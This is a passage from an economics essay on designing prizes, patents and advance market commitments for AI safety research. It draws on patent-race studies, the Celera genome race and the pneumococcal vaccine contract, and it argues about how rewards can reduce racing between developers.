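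Hill and Stein's study of crystallographers remains the best evidence that rewarding priority lowers quality. However, the crystallographers' reward was scientific credit, and the study did not compare prizes with patents. A sponsor could fill part of this gap cheaply. Williams recommends small field experiments, and Graff Zivin and Lyons have already run one on how a contest divides its prize money. A similar experiment could randomly assign teams to one of two contests, one rewarding the first working solution and the other rewarding the best solution by a fixed date. Judges would then test every entry without knowing which contest it came from.

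## Dividing the reward between the first finisher and the rest

A sponsor can make people race more or less without changing the total it pays. Most of what economists know about reshaping a reward of a given size comes from patents, where a legislature can let an inventor earn the same profit from strong protection for a few years or weak protection for many. This choice matters a lot to customers but has little effect on how hard inventors race. To slow a race, a sponsor has to change what the runner-up gets.

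### Long, narrow patents and short, broad ones

A patent's length is the number of years it lasts, and its breadth is how different a rival product must be to avoid infringing. An inventor with a broad patent can charge more because customers have no close substitute. *Optimal Patent Length and Breadth* (Gilbert and Shapiro, 1990) uses a model in which breadth sets the highest price the inventor can charge. It gives conditions under which the best patent never expires and is only just broad enough to provide the reward the inventor needs.

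The program in the earlier example costs nothing to copy and has demand P = 10 − Q, where Q is now in millions of copies a year. Assume the company needs to earn $100 million, with no discounting. With a broad patent, it charges $5 and earns $25 million a year, so it needs four years. The deadweight loss is $12.5 million a year, or $50 million in total. If a narrower patent holds the price to $2, the company sells eight million copies and earns $16 million a year, so it needs six and a quarter years. The deadweight loss falls to $2 million a year, or $12.5 million in total.

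The narrow patent causes a quarter of the loss because lowering the price reduces the loss faster than the profit. Cutting the price from $5 to $2 lowers the annual profit by 36% and the annual loss by 84%. With a discount rate of 5%, a patent that never expired could match the value of the four-year one at a price just under 50 cents.

Other economists reached different conclusions, partly because they meant different things by breadth, as Meller (2023) points out in *Incentives in R&D markets*. In a 1992 model by Gallini, breadth is a rival's cost of inventing around the patent, and it doesn't affect the price. The best patent is broad enough to deter imitators and no longer than necessary. In Klemperer's 1990 model, either a narrow or a broad patent can be best. A narrow patent leads some customers to settle for a cheaper imitation they like less, while a broad one allows a higher price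 that leads some to give up the product. Which patent is better depends on which of these losses is larger.

*Patent Races and Optimal Patent Breadth and Length* (Denicolò, 1996) extended this work to many firms racing for one patent. Long, narrow patents are best if each increase in breadth harms society more than the last and adds less to the incentive to invent, as in the example. Short, broad patents are best if the opposite is true, and are more likely to be best when competition between sellers is inefficient, since a narrow patent relies on that competition to benefit customers.

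A sponsor who grants exclusive rights to an AI safety tool could use this lesson to cap the price and extend the term. But the developer can't earn the reward over six years if the tool becomes obsolete in two. More importantly, the four-year and six-year patents both give the winner $100 million and the loser nothing, so a company has the same reason to skip a month of tests to get ahead under either.

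A patent's breadth can affect the race if it changes what the loser can still sell. IPWatchdog's *How Patent Races Impact Innovation* (2020) summarises a study of patent races in which the losers did less follow-on work and had to invent around the winner's patent. The runner-up loses less by finishing second if the patent is narrow enough for it to sell its own version.

### The gap between first and second

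Suppose two evenly matched teams compete for a total of $100 million. The sponsor can give it all to the first finisher, or give $70 million to the first and $30 million to the second. Each team's expected reward is $50 million either way, but splitting the money reduces the gap between first and second place from $100 million to $40 million.

A team's expected reward is the second prize plus the team's chance of winning multiplied by the difference between the first and second prizes. If an extra month of tests lowers that chance by 5 percentage points, the team's expected reward falls by 5% of that difference.

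| First prize / second prize ($ million) | Average reward | Gap | Cost of the extra month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 50 | 100 | 5 |
| 70 / 30 | 50 | 40 | 2 |
| 50 / 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

If the tests would save the team $3 million in later repairs, the team runs them under a 70/30 split but not when the winner takes everything.

Gan's formula gives a similar result. If the sponsor's reward were all that two developers had at stake, moving from a 100/0 split to 70/30 would lower the prize share from 1 to 0.4 and the racing hurdle from 8.0% to 3.5% a month. Frontier developers have far more at stake, so the commercial gap between finishing first and second would remain even if the sponsor paid both equally.

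The sponsor has to fund the runner-up's prize by reducing the first prize. If it keeps the first prize at $100 million and adds $30 million for second place, the gap shrinks to $70 million, but the average reward for two teams rises from $50 million to $65 million. The higher average may attract more teams, and the extra rivals could make everyone hurry.

### Letting the runner-up use its own invention

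Under American patent law, an inventor who finishes second can infringe a patent without knowing of the first inventor's work. Copyright and trade-secret law are more lenient. The difference matters because inventors often reach the same result at nearly the same time. *Patent Reform* (Shapiro, 2007) gives the telephone (Bell and Gray) and the integrated circuit (Kilby and Noyce) as examples. An independent-invention defence would let the runner-up use its own invention free of charge, while the first finisher would keep the patent and could still enforce it against everyone else.

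Shapiro argues that without this defence, patents can reward the first finisher for far more than it contributed. If two companies would have produced the same safety tool a month apart, the first company contributes one month of earlier use. But its patent rewards it as if nobody else would have invented the tool for many years.

*The Independent-Invention Defense in Intellectual Property* (Maurer and Scotchmer, 1998) shows that the defence can also reduce the number of companies in a race. Suppose that any company can develop the program in the example for $6 million, and that a patent on it is worth $25 million. Without the defence, four companies enter. Each has a one-in-four chance of winning the patent, and that chance is worth $6.25 million. A fifth company would expect to lose money.

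With the defence, every company that develops the program can sell it. If three companies enter and each decides how many copies to supply, the price falls to $2.50 and each earns $6.25 million. A fourth company would reduce that to $4 million each, so it stays out. Each company that enters expects the same reward as before, but the gap between winning and losing falls from $25 million to nothing. The companies spend $18 million on research instead of $24 million. The net benefit to society, including the gain to customers, rises from $13.5 million to about $29 million.

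The defence can lower prices even when only one company has done the research. Since a rival could reinvent the program for $6 million, the patent holder has a reason to license other companies and let the price fall until reinvention is no longer profitable. In Maurer and Scotchmer's model, the patent holder would license two companies for a royalty of about $1.12 a copy. The price would fall from $5 to about $3.06 without anyone repeating the research, and the patent holder would still collect about $21 million.

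This works only if reinventing the program costs roughly as much as inventing it. If rivals can copy it cheaply, the price has to fall so far that the inventor can't recover its costs. Courts would therefore need proof that a rival developed the program independently. Maurer and Scotchmer point to the "clean rooms" in which software companies isolate engineers from a competitor's work. Such proof would have been useful in the Navier–Stokes dispute.

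Maurer and Scotchmer also warn that the defence could slow innovation if larger rewards lead to faster invention. They can't test this with their model, because it leaves out timing. For a new vaccine the delay would be a serious drawback, but a sponsor worried about AI being developed too fast might welcome it.

Shapiro argues for the defence even when having several teams try different approaches is useful. The defence is worthwhile if a monopoly causes more deadweight loss per dollar of profit than two competing sellers do. In the example, that loss is 50 cents under a monopoly and 25 cents with two sellers. A legislature could make up for the lower profit by extending the patent.

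### Objections to the defence

Samson Vermont, a legal scholar, proposed a version of the defence in *Independent Invention as a Defense to Patent Infringement* (2006). It would cover a runner-up who finished before receiving notice that someone else had succeeded. Vermont argues that the smaller reward would usually be enough, because a result that two teams can reach independently was probably not very hard to reach.

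Mark Lemley, another legal scholar, raised three objections, and Vermont (2007) replied in *The Angel is in the Big Picture*. The most worrying is that several people often reach the most important inventions at about the same time, so the defence would cut rewards where delay does the most harm. Vermont concedes this and recommends a few years of study before changing the law.

Lemley also worries that when an invention is cheap to devise but expensive to test, as drugs can be, a runner-up could rely on the first company's trials. Vermont answers that the American drug regulator already gives a company that runs trials five years of exclusivity, which lawmakers could extend. The same problem could arise with AI safety methods, because a second developer may adopt a method and assume that the first developer's tests also apply to its own model. A sponsor that pays runners-up should therefore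 require each of them to test its own system.

Lemley's third objection is that buyers would pay less for patents if unknown rivals might have a right to use the invention. Vermont thinks the added uncertainty would be small, since courts already reject almost half of litigated patents. The law could limit this uncertainty further by letting a runner-up transfer the right to only one other party.

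Lemley suggested milder reforms, such as sparing independent inventors the extra damages that courts can impose for knowing infringement. Vermont suspects this could encourage racing, because it would make losing less frightening while hardly reducing the value of winning.

### Runner-up patents and journals' grace periods

Any scheme for paying runners-up needs a rule about how late they can finish. Shapiro would presume that a company worked independently if it finished before the patent holder disclosed the invention, unless the patent holder could show that the company had received private information. After the disclosure, independence becomes much harder to prove.

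Henry (2010), in *Runner-up Patents*, instead proposes that anyone who makes the same invention within a fixed period after the first inventor should share the patent. Henry accepts that this may weaken the incentive to do research, but finds that the benefits of competition outweigh the loss under very general conditions. A legislature could adjust this period along with the patent's breadth and length.

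Some scientific journals already have such a window. PLOS, a non-profit publisher, explains in *Complementary Research* that the journal won't hold a rival's paper against scientists if it was published after they submitted their own, or up to six months before. PLOS's *The importance of being second* says that six of its journals that select for novelty have adopted the six-month rule, which gives scooped authors time to finish their work rigorously. The policy can't make other scientists cite the second paper as often as the first, so it removes only part of the penalty that Hill and Stein measured.

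Six months is enough to finish a project already under way but usually too short to complete one from scratch. A crystallography laboratory that started after reading a rival's paper would almost certainly take longer than that.

AI researchers can copy much faster. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof took only a week, so even a one-month window could reward a team that started after hearing about the first result.

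### When to end the race

A sponsor also has to decide how much work contestants must complete before one of them wins. *Optimal Rules for Patent Races* (Judd, Schmedders and Yeltekin, 2002) models two firms that must complete five or ten stages of research to make a useful product. The sponsor sets the size of the prize and chooses a stage, and the first firm to reach that stage gets the exclusive right to finish the work and collect the prize.

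If paying the prize does no economic damage and the firms have similar costs, the sponsor does best by picking one firm at random and paying it the full social value of the invention when it finishes, instead of holding a race. That firm then has good reason to work at the right speed, and nobody duplicates its research.

A race becomes useful when large prizes are costly to fund, because rivalry makes firms work hard for less money. In one set of results for equally efficient firms, once each dollar of prize money does 25 cents of economic damage, the best prize falls from 100% of the invention's value to 10%, and the best finish line moves from the start to the last stage. Races can also weed out less efficient firms. In the 2012 version of their paper, Judd and colleagues conclude that races are undesirable only if prizes do little economic damage, the firms are similar, and the sponsor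 cares about the firms' costs and profits as well as consumers.

This conclusion could mislead the sponsor of an AI reward, because the model does not include accidents. A sponsor who offers a small prize and relies on rivalry saves money, but people harmed by a rushed system may lose much more than the sponsor saves.

In the model, the winner also slows down sharply once it no longer has a competitor. Judd and colleagues treat this as a drawback, but a sponsor might want a developer to have time for careful tests. The sponsor could provide that time by choosing the winner before the system is finished, much as crystallographers once left a protein to whoever first grew its crystals. The developer might not spend the time on tests, so the sponsor should withhold most of the money until the finished system passes them.

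### What a shared prize gives up

Sharing a prize may make people less adventurous. Graff Zivin and Lyons (2021), in *The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance*, tested this in a software contest they ran with the biotechnology company Thermo Fisher in Baja California, Mexico. The 184 participants, some alone and some in teams, had 54 hours to design software to help small clinics and laboratories access good medical equipment. The researchers randomly assigned them to two groups, each with $15,000 in prizes. In one group the best entry won the full amount, and in the other the top ten entries each won between $600 and $6,000.

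About a third of the contestants in each group submitted an entry. Judges ranked the winner-take-all entries almost 25% higher for novelty, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.042). The judges did not know which prizes each contestant was competing for, according to *The Size of the Prize Affected Technology Innovation Competition*, a summary by the NBER, an American economics research organisation. The winner-take-all entries also ranked somewhat higher overall, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Most contestants, including the winner of the $15,000, said they preferred shared prizes.

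The likely explanation is that a safe entry that might come fifth is worth something only when fifth place pays. The evidence is limited to 42 entries from a single weekend. The experiment also can't show whether a winner-take-all prize makes people careless. Everyone had the same deadline and the judges scored merit, so nobody gained by finishing early.

That design would suit a sponsor who wants new ideas from outside researchers. It can encourage bold attempts by paying the best entry much more than the rest, without paying extra for speed. A sponsor that wants frontier developers to run a known list of safety tests has less need for novelty, so it loses little by paying them equally.

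### Choosing the terms of an AI reward

A sponsor that pays runners-up has to choose how long to wait for them, how much to pay them, what they must achieve and how many can win. Developers could exploit each of these rules.

If the waiting period begins when a team claims success, that team can gain by announcing too early, since its rivals then have less time to finish. The sponsor should start the period only when an independent judge confirms the result. A sudden cutoff can also cause a rush. With a $30 million second prize and a six-month window, a team that finishes a day late loses the whole sum. If the prize instead fell by $2.5 million a month over a year, a month's delay would cost a team at most $2.5 million.

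The sponsor could discourage copying by requiring teams to register before anyone wins and to regularly deposit dated records of their work with a neutral party. These requirements matter only if the sponsor is paying for discoveries, since copying helps when the sponsor wants several developers to adopt the same safeguard.

A large second prize reduces haste but also encourages companies to fake a runner-up. A company could enter through a subsidiary and collect both the $70 million first prize and the $30 million second prize, or give its solution to a friendly competitor in return for part of the second prize. The rules should treat companies under common control as one contestant and require winners to disclose any side payments. If nobody earns the second prize, the sponsor should keep the money. If it went to the first finisher instead, the leader could gain $30 million by obstructing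 its rivals or getting so far ahead that they missed the window.

The sponsor should set the standards before work begins and make the runner-up's as high as the winner's. Otherwise a team that falls behind may do just enough to collect the second prize. Once the first finisher's method is public, later teams may also learn how to pass the test without making their systems safer. Judges can make this harder by giving each team test cases it hasn't seen.

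Limiting the number of winners can still cause a race, but for the last prize instead of first place. Suppose five developers compete for three prizes of $30 million each. Finishing first is worth no more than finishing third, but the developer in fourth place gets nothing, so those near the cutoff still have a strong reason to hurry. The sponsor could instead divide $90 million among everyone who qualifies by a fixed date. Each would get $30 million if three qualified, or $18 million if all five did. But a developer would gain whenever a rival failed, and might withhold a safety finding that would help others qualify. The sponsor can avoid both problems by promising each developer $18 million if it qualifies, regardless of how the others do, which would cost at most $90 million.

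## Rewarding work that others will build on

Researchers who solve one problem often give others a starting point for the next, which economists call cumulative innovation. This makes rewards harder to design, because paying one inventor affects what the next can earn. AI adds a further difficulty, since people who build on a safety result may use it to make models more capable.

### Paying the first inventor without stopping the second

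Most economists used to study inventions and patent races one at a time. Scotchmer (1991), in *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, objected that this ignores what early inventors do for later ones. An early inventor who gets none of the profit from later inventions may have too little reason to start, but if the law gives the early inventor too much of that profit, the later inventor may not bother.

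Suppose one company can spend $13 million to develop a method for reading some of what happens inside an AI model, and the method would earn $8 million by itself. A second company could spend $18 million to turn the method into a monitor that detects deception, which would earn $30 million. Together the companies would spend $31 million and earn $38 million. But if the second company can use the method for free, the first would lose $5 million, so it doesn't develop the method and the second can't build the monitor.

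Now suppose the first company has a patent that also covers the monitor. The second company can afford a licence fee of up to $12 million, and the first needs at least $5 million. If they negotiate before the second company builds anything and split its $12 million profit equally, the fee is $6 million and both gain. If they negotiate after the second company has spent its $18 million, they are dividing the full $30 million. An equal split would leave the second company with $15 million, less than it spent, so it won't build the monitor if it foresees this.

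Jerry Green and Suzanne Scotchmer showed in 1995 that the first inventor's patent doesn't prevent worthwhile improvements as long as the two sides can bargain efficiently. But the first inventor usually can't get all the profit from an improvement. If the method had cost $15 million, a $6 million fee would no longer cover the first company's loss, although the two products together would still earn $5 million more than they cost. Green and Scotchmer therefore concluded that patents should last longer when different firms make successive inventions.

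Bargaining can also fail because the patent owner doesn't know what an improvement is worth. *Patents and Cumulative Innovation* (Galasso and Schankerman, 2015) models this case. Suppose the monitor might earn either $30 million or $20 million, and only the companies able to build it know which. The owner can ask for $2 million, which a company would always accept, or for $12 million, which it would accept only if the monitor is worth $30 million. If the chance of the higher value exceeds one in six, the owner earns more on average by asking for $12 million, but then a monitor worth $20 million never gets built.

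But without the patent, two companies that could build the monitor may each hold back for fear that the other will also try, since only one can win the market. When the two values are equally likely, someone builds the monitor 66% of the time without the patent and 50% of the time with it. If the chance of the higher value is above 90% or below about 17%, the monitor is more likely to be built with the patent. So we can't tell from theory alone whether patents help or hinder later inventors.

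### Buyouts for a series of inventors

*Rewarding Sequential Innovators* (Hopenhayn, Llobet and Mitchell, 2006) studies how best to reward successive inventors when the sponsor can see neither the quality of an idea nor the effort put into developing it. Cash works badly in that situation because, as Hopenhayn and Mitchell (1999) point out in *Innovation Fertility and Patent Design*, it attracts worthless inventions if anyone can produce one that looks valuable. An exclusive right to sell avoids this because it is worth nothing unless customers want the product. But each exclusive right the sponsor gives one inventor leaves less exclusivity to offer the next.

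The best policy in the 2006 model is a menu of patents that never expire, with wider scope for better ideas. Inventors can choose from this menu through a buyout scheme. Each inventor commits at the start to a maximum price at which it will sell its rights to a later inventor. The higher the maximum, the larger the fee the inventor pays. The later inventor has to pay that price and then buy a similar contract of its own.

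Suppose a higher maximum price would bring an inventor an extra $4 million on average when it sells, and keep the inventor in the market two years longer because fewer rivals would want to buy. An inventor whose product earns $5 million a year would gain $14 million from the higher price, while one whose product earns $500,000 a year would gain $5 million. If the higher price costs an extra $6 million in fees, only the inventor with the better product will choose it, so the sponsor does not have to judge either idea.

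Later inventors will buy only if their improvement is worth more than the price, so only large improvements go ahead. Because the price is fixed in advance, the first inventor can't demand more after a later one has spent its money. Kremer's buyout, by contrast, uses public money to make a single invention free for everyone.

Inventors need more help when their inventions quickly lead to better ones that replace them. If a product earns $5 million a year, its inventor earns $50 million if it is replaced after ten years but only $5 million if it is replaced after one. Hopenhayn and Mitchell conclude that the inventions most useful to later researchers can earn their inventors the least. They propose letting inventors choose between a broad patent and a long one. An inventor who expects to be overtaken soon would choose the broad patent, since the later years of a long one would be worth little.

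Exclusive rights become riskier when the same rivals keep building on each other's work, as frontier developers do. *Rewarding Duopoly Innovators* (Hopenhayn and Mitchell, 2011) finds that the plan that best encourages two such firms to innovate eventually promises nearly everything to one of them. A sponsor who rewarded frontier developers with exclusive rights might end up with a single dominant developer.

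### Should one company control what comes next?

In 1977 the legal scholar Edmund Kitch argued for granting broad patents early in an invention's development. He reasoned that the owner could then invest in improvements without fear of theft and coordinate the work of other firms, which might otherwise race to make the same improvement. *Patent rights, innovation, and firm exit* gives some support to this concern, because in its model a court ruling that strikes down a patent triggers a race to build on the invention.

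Merges and Nelson, in *On the Complex Economics of Patent Scope*, doubt that a single owner will develop a technology better than competitors would. They examine how courts treated important early patents. William Sawyer and Albon Man, for example, had found that carbonised paper worked as a light-bulb filament, but claimed every carbonised fibrous or textile material in their patent. Thomas Edison tested many materials before finding a suitable part of a bamboo plant, and told the Supreme Court that their patent had not made his search any easier. The Court rejected the broad claim in 1895. George Selden's patent on cars with light petrol engines survived two rulings before an appeal court limited it to the kind of engine he had used.

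The Wright brothers' broad patent is another example. It led to years of litigation with other American aircraft makers, until the industry pooled its patents in 1917 under pressure from the US government, which needed warplanes.

Merges and Nelson conclude that the law should favor competition in improvements, provided this doesn't greatly reduce the first inventor's reward. Case histories show how easily an early inventor can claim work that others still have to do, though they can't show how fast these industries would have grown under different rulings.

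The broad early right Kitch proposes is itself a valuable reward for finishing first, so firms may race to obtain it instead of racing to make the improvements. In frontier AI, such a right would also let one developer decide who could work on making the technology safer.

### Patents in court

Galasso and Schankerman tested whether patents hold back later work by studying 1,357 decisions of the American appeal court that hears patent cases. The court assigns three judges to each case at random, and some judges strike down patents more readily than others, so a patent's survival depends partly on luck. The study measures later work by how often other inventors' patents cite the disputed one. Inventors have to cite a relevant patent even after a court has struck it down.

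Losing a patent raised these citations by about 50% over the next five years. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 120%. The increase began only after two years, which suggests that it came from new research rather than publicity about the case. Patents more than 15 years old showed no effect, as one would expect when protection is about to end anyway.

The effect varied widely by field and firm size. Striking down a patent raised citations by an estimated 178% in computers and communications, 203% in electronics, and 320% in medical instruments and biotechnology. It had no clear effect in drugs, chemicals or mechanical technology. The increase came entirely from small firms citing patents that had belonged to large ones.

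These patents had already encouraged whatever research led to them. The study therefore shows what happens when a court removes a patent, but not how many inventions people would have made if they had never expected a patent.

### Celera and the human genome

*Intellectual property rights and innovation* (Williams, 2012) studies a race between the public Human Genome Project and a private company, Celera. The public project put every gene it sequenced on an open website. Celera published a draft genome in 2001 but charged large fees for its data and made companies negotiate a licence for any commercial discovery. This protection covered 1,682 genes and lasted at most two years, because the public project would sequence the same genes by 2003, as everyone knew at the time.

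By 2009 Celera's genes had an average of 1.2 publications on how they affect health and other traits, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. About 3% of Celera's genes had led to a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the others. Celera might have ended up with less promising genes, so Williams also checked whether research on a gene increased when its protection ended, and whether genes with longer protection attracted less research. These checks pointed to a lasting reduction of about 20% to 30% in research and product development, even though the protection was brief and had a known end date.

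But the race may also have led to the whole genome being sequenced sooner. After Celera announced its plan, the public project moved its target from 2005 to 2003. It also decided to release a rough draft early instead of producing a near-perfect sequence first. Williams therefore concludes only that, once Celera had entered, paying it a lump sum and making the data public might have worked better, not that Celera did more harm than good.

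### Gene patents and patent races

Patents on genes seem to have done less harm. *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (Sampat and Williams, 2019) compared genes in successful and unsuccessful patent applications, and also used the fact that some patent examiners are stricter than others. It found that patented genes had looked more valuable even before they were patented, which would distort a simple comparison with unpatented genes. It also found that, on average, the patents had no important effect on later research or commercial investment.

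Thompson and Kuhn (2017), in *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?*, studied what the racing firms themselves do after a patent race. Two firms can unknowingly apply to patent the same invention, because an application usually stays secret for 18 months. The examiner then rejects the later firm's overlapping claims, and Thompson and Kuhn use these rejections to identify races. By this measure, 10% to 11% of American patents were in a race. The share was highest in computers (15.7%) and lowest in biotechnology (4.9%).

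When two firms filed within six months of each other, the order was largely due to chance. Winners were 11% more likely than losers to do related follow-on work, and did 14% more of it. Two thirds of the losers still obtained a narrower patent. The study compares winners with losers, so it doesn't show whether the race increased or reduced their combined research. But it suggests that a reward for finishing first can also give the winner a modest advantage in follow-on work.

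### Why the results differ

A new computer may use inventions covered by hundreds of patents with many different owners, whereas a drug usually depends on only a few. The more licences a company needs, the more likely one negotiation is to fail. Small firms are in a weaker position because they have few patents of their own to trade. In Galasso and Schankerman's data, patents held back later work mainly in fields where products are complex and patents have many different owners.

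The two gene studies also concern different kinds of protection. A patent owner has to explain how the invention works. Gallini (2002), in *The Economics of Patents*, notes that even where strong patents discourage later inventions, they bring out knowledge that inventors might otherwise keep secret. Celera instead used contracts that stopped people from passing on its data. The effect in the court study was largest in the category that includes biotechnology, but this can be consistent with the finding that gene patents did little harm. Cases that reach an appeal court tend to involve unusually valuable patents, and losing even these patents had no clear effect in most cases.

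Frontier AI is closer to the Celera case than to an ordinary gene patent, because developers rely on secrecy and contracts. Its products are also complex, and many small research groups want to build on technology that large companies own. However, a few companies own most of the important technology, and in the court study, concentrated ownership made patents less likely to hold back later work. A sponsor should expect secret or expensive safety methods to slow outside researchers, but has no good estimate of how much.

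### Making publication a condition of the reward

A safety method protects people only when developers use it. Suppose four developers each account for a quarter of the risk, and a method halves the risk from any developer that adopts it. Total risk falls by an eighth if one developer keeps the method to itself, and by half if all four use it.

A sponsor can require the winner to publish the method and license any patents on it free of charge. The rules should require enough detail, code and data for another team to reproduce the result, and the sponsor could hold back part of the money until a team has done so. These conditions also reduce the incentive to race for the reward, because the winner no longer gets exclusive use of the method along with the prize.

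The Human Genome Project offers a precedent. In 1996, the heads of its largest laboratories agreed to the Bermuda rules, which required researchers to post genetic data on an open website within 24 hours. The previous American policy had allowed six months. Laboratories that broke the rules could expect it to count against them when they next applied for a grant.

A frontier developer depends less on a prize than a grant holder does on its funder, so it can more easily turn down a prize that requires publication. Suppose a safety method would bring a developer $40 million in extra profit if it stayed secret and $15 million if rivals could use it. Publishing would cost the developer $25 million, so it would refuse a smaller prize. The sponsor would then hear mainly from people with less valuable methods, as the Royal Society of Arts did when it made winners give up their patents. Outside researchers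 who don't sell AI models have less to lose by publishing and may accept far less money.

A sponsor could also ask for a narrower licence. In the earlier example, it could pay the first company $6 million to make its method free to use in other safety tools, while the company continued to charge for other uses. The first company would cover its costs, and the second could build the monitor without negotiating. A later prize could reserve a share for earlier published work the winner relied on. An independent judge would have to divide that share, since winners might otherwise give the credit to their friends.

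### When safety work makes models more capable

Training AI systems on human feedback is a well-documented case of safety research that also made AI more useful. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained systems by asking people which of two behaviours they preferred. They did this partly to deal with goals that are hard to write down, a central problem in alignment. In 2022 OpenAI used this approach to train language models to follow instructions. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI used similar training for ChatGPT, released that November.

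It is hard to say how much this research accelerated AI, because nobody knows how long developers would otherwise have taken to find something similar. But the research clearly made language models better products. A reward for getting models to do what people want might have the same effect, even if capability was not among its criteria.

Before offering a reward, a sponsor can ask whether developers would pay for the result even if they didn't care about safety. If they would, the result probably makes models more useful, and the sponsor may be paying for work that would happen anyway. A better test for deception or stronger protection against the theft of model weights is less likely to improve a product directly.

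Even a pure safety result can encourage developers to go faster, because it makes speed less dangerous. In Gan's model, if safety research produced knowledge 25% faster and developers kept their current pace, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But racing developers respond by raising the share of their computing power that goes to capability research from 50% to 61%, so the probability falls only to 66%. For this and larger improvements, the faster race cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain. Most of the benefit remains, so this is a weak argument against funding safety research, but sponsors who ignore the effect will overestimate how much their funding reduces risk.

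### If every developer published its capability findings

A single developer that published its capability findings would help its rivals catch up, and close races tend to be the most intense. But Gan finds that open source in its ideal form, where all developers publish everything at once, would slow them to the pace they would choose under a common rule.

Under ideal open publication, all developers work from the same body of knowledge. A developer that does more research brings the next advance forward for everyone, so it doesn't get ahead or improve its chance of winning the commercial prize. It also can't leave most of the added danger to its rivals while keeping the benefit of speed. With three developers, each does a third of the research and so has a third of the effect on the shared timetable and the shared risk. The racing hurdle therefore falls from 8.3% to 0.25%. The probability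 of catastrophe would then be 6%, as under a common rule, compared with 12% if developers kept their findings private but the commercial prize no longer depended on speed.

In the economics of cumulative innovation, inventors who have to give their work away usually do too little of it. But a sponsor may want developers to do less frontier capability research.

Real publication falls short of this ideal in three ways:

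- **Delay.** A developer that publishes late keeps its lead in the meantime. With Gan's baseline numbers, a three-month lead multiplies its odds against a rival by about 1.25.
- **Private research.** A developer gains most if it reads everyone else's findings and keeps some of its own secret, so it again has a reason to speed up.
- **Foreign rivals.** Developers in other countries can read published findings without publishing theirs. Gan's model leaves them out.

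A sponsor can't fix these problems by paying one developer to publish. It would need an agreement among all the main developers and a way to find out what they were withholding. Until then, the result is more useful as evidence about why developers race than as a practical plan for stopping them.

### The danger of misuse

Open publication also gives dangerous knowledge to people who would use it to do harm. Anyone who downloads a powerful model's weights can train it further to remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take the weights back. Safety research that shows how to defeat a model's safeguards helps developers repair them, but until they do, it also helps criminals. Gan's model covers only the danger that AI systems pursue goals their makers didn't intend, so its 6% doesn't include deliberate misuse.

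This objection is strongest for model weights and detailed methods of attack, and much weaker for most tests and monitoring tools. A sponsor could let independent security experts decide what the winner should publish. For a method of attack, the sponsor could adopt a common practice in software security, where researchers tell the affected company first and publish after it has had time to fix the problem.

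The winner shouldn't be the only developer to benefit from that waiting period. The sponsor can require the winner to share the result with every affected developer on the same day, under terms that forbid passing it on. Sharing it this way would protect users of all their models without giving the winner a head start or publishing the attack.

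## Setting up an advance market commitment

An advance market commitment (AMC) is useful when a sponsor can describe the product it wants, but too few customers would pay enough to cover the cost of developing and making it. Levine explains for Invest in Results that any company with a qualifying product can claim the subsidy.

Because the sponsor pays per sale, it can spread the money over several suppliers, and a late one can still earn its share, if the contract is written to allow this. The AMC for pneumococcal vaccines is the best-documented example.

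### The pneumococcal vaccine contract

In 2007 the World Health Organization estimated that pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis, killed more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Rich countries already had a vaccine, but it didn't cover some strains common in poor countries. Two companies, GSK and Wyeth (which Pfizer later bought), were in the late stages of testing vaccines that covered those strains.

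That year Canada, Italy, Norway, Russia, the United Kingdom and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) describe the terms, which they helped design, in *Advance Market Commitments*. Each supplier signed a ten-year contract to provide a set number of doses a year for no more than $3.50 each. Planners expected poor countries to need 200 million doses a year. A supplier that committed to provide a given share of that total received the same share of the fund, paid as a subsidy on the first doses it sold.

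In 2010 GSK and Pfizer each committed to 30 million doses a year, 15% of 200 million, so each could earn 15% of the fund, or $225 million. Snyder, Begor and Berndt work through GSK's contract in *Economic Perspectives On The Advance Market Commitment For Pneumococcal Vaccines*. At first the company received $7 a dose, half of it from the fund. The $225 million was enough to cover that half for about 64 million doses, a little over two years' supply, and after that GSK received only $3.50 a dose. The average price over the full 300 million doses comes to $4.25.

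The poorest countries paid $0.20 of the $3.50. Most of the rest came from Gavi, an alliance that helps poor countries buy vaccines. The $1.5 billion was therefore the smaller part of the total cost. Snyder and colleagues calculate that buying all 200 million doses every year for ten years would have cost Gavi another $6.3 billion.

The suppliers carried much of the risk, because they had to deliver up to 30 million doses a year if countries wanted them, but Gavi could order fewer. UNICEF, which buys the vaccines for Gavi, reduced this risk for GSK by guaranteeing to buy at least 20% of the promised supply in the first year, 15% in the second and 10% in the third.

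### Why the money follows capacity

A vaccine factory is expensive to build and has few other uses. Once it exists, a large buyer can push the vaccine's price down towards the cost of running the factory, because the company would rather sell cheaply than leave the factory idle. A company that expects this will build too small a factory or none at all. Economists call this a hold-up problem, and fixing the price before construction helps to solve it.

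A fixed subsidy on each dose is not enough. The original plan would have let one company collect the whole fund however small its factory was. Snyder and colleagues simulated what a single profit-seeking supplier would do with and without a limit on its share of the fund. Without a limit, it would supply only 55 million doses a year and, at a subsidy of $3.50 a dose, still collect the full $1.5 billion in just under eight years. If its share depended on how much it committed to supply, it would supply all 200 million doses a year, because a factory for 55 million would earn it only $412.5 million in subsidy. The net social benefit, meaning the value of the health gains minus all payments to the supplier, would rise from $1.7 billion to $9.1 billion.

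Competition can have the same effect. With three suppliers and no limit on shares, each wants to sell before the others use up the fund, and together they again supply 200 million doses. Tying each supplier's share to its commitment produces the same output without this small race for the money.

### Near and distant targets

Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed AMCs in 2004 for products such as a malaria vaccine, which then seemed many years away. The pneumococcal vaccines, by contrast, were almost ready. Kremer and colleagues explain that a sponsor has different worries when a product is that close.

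For a product close to the market, the research is mostly over, and the sponsor mainly needs companies to build enough capacity. The sponsor can read the trial results and write an exact specification but, unlike the companies, doesn't know what the product costs to make.

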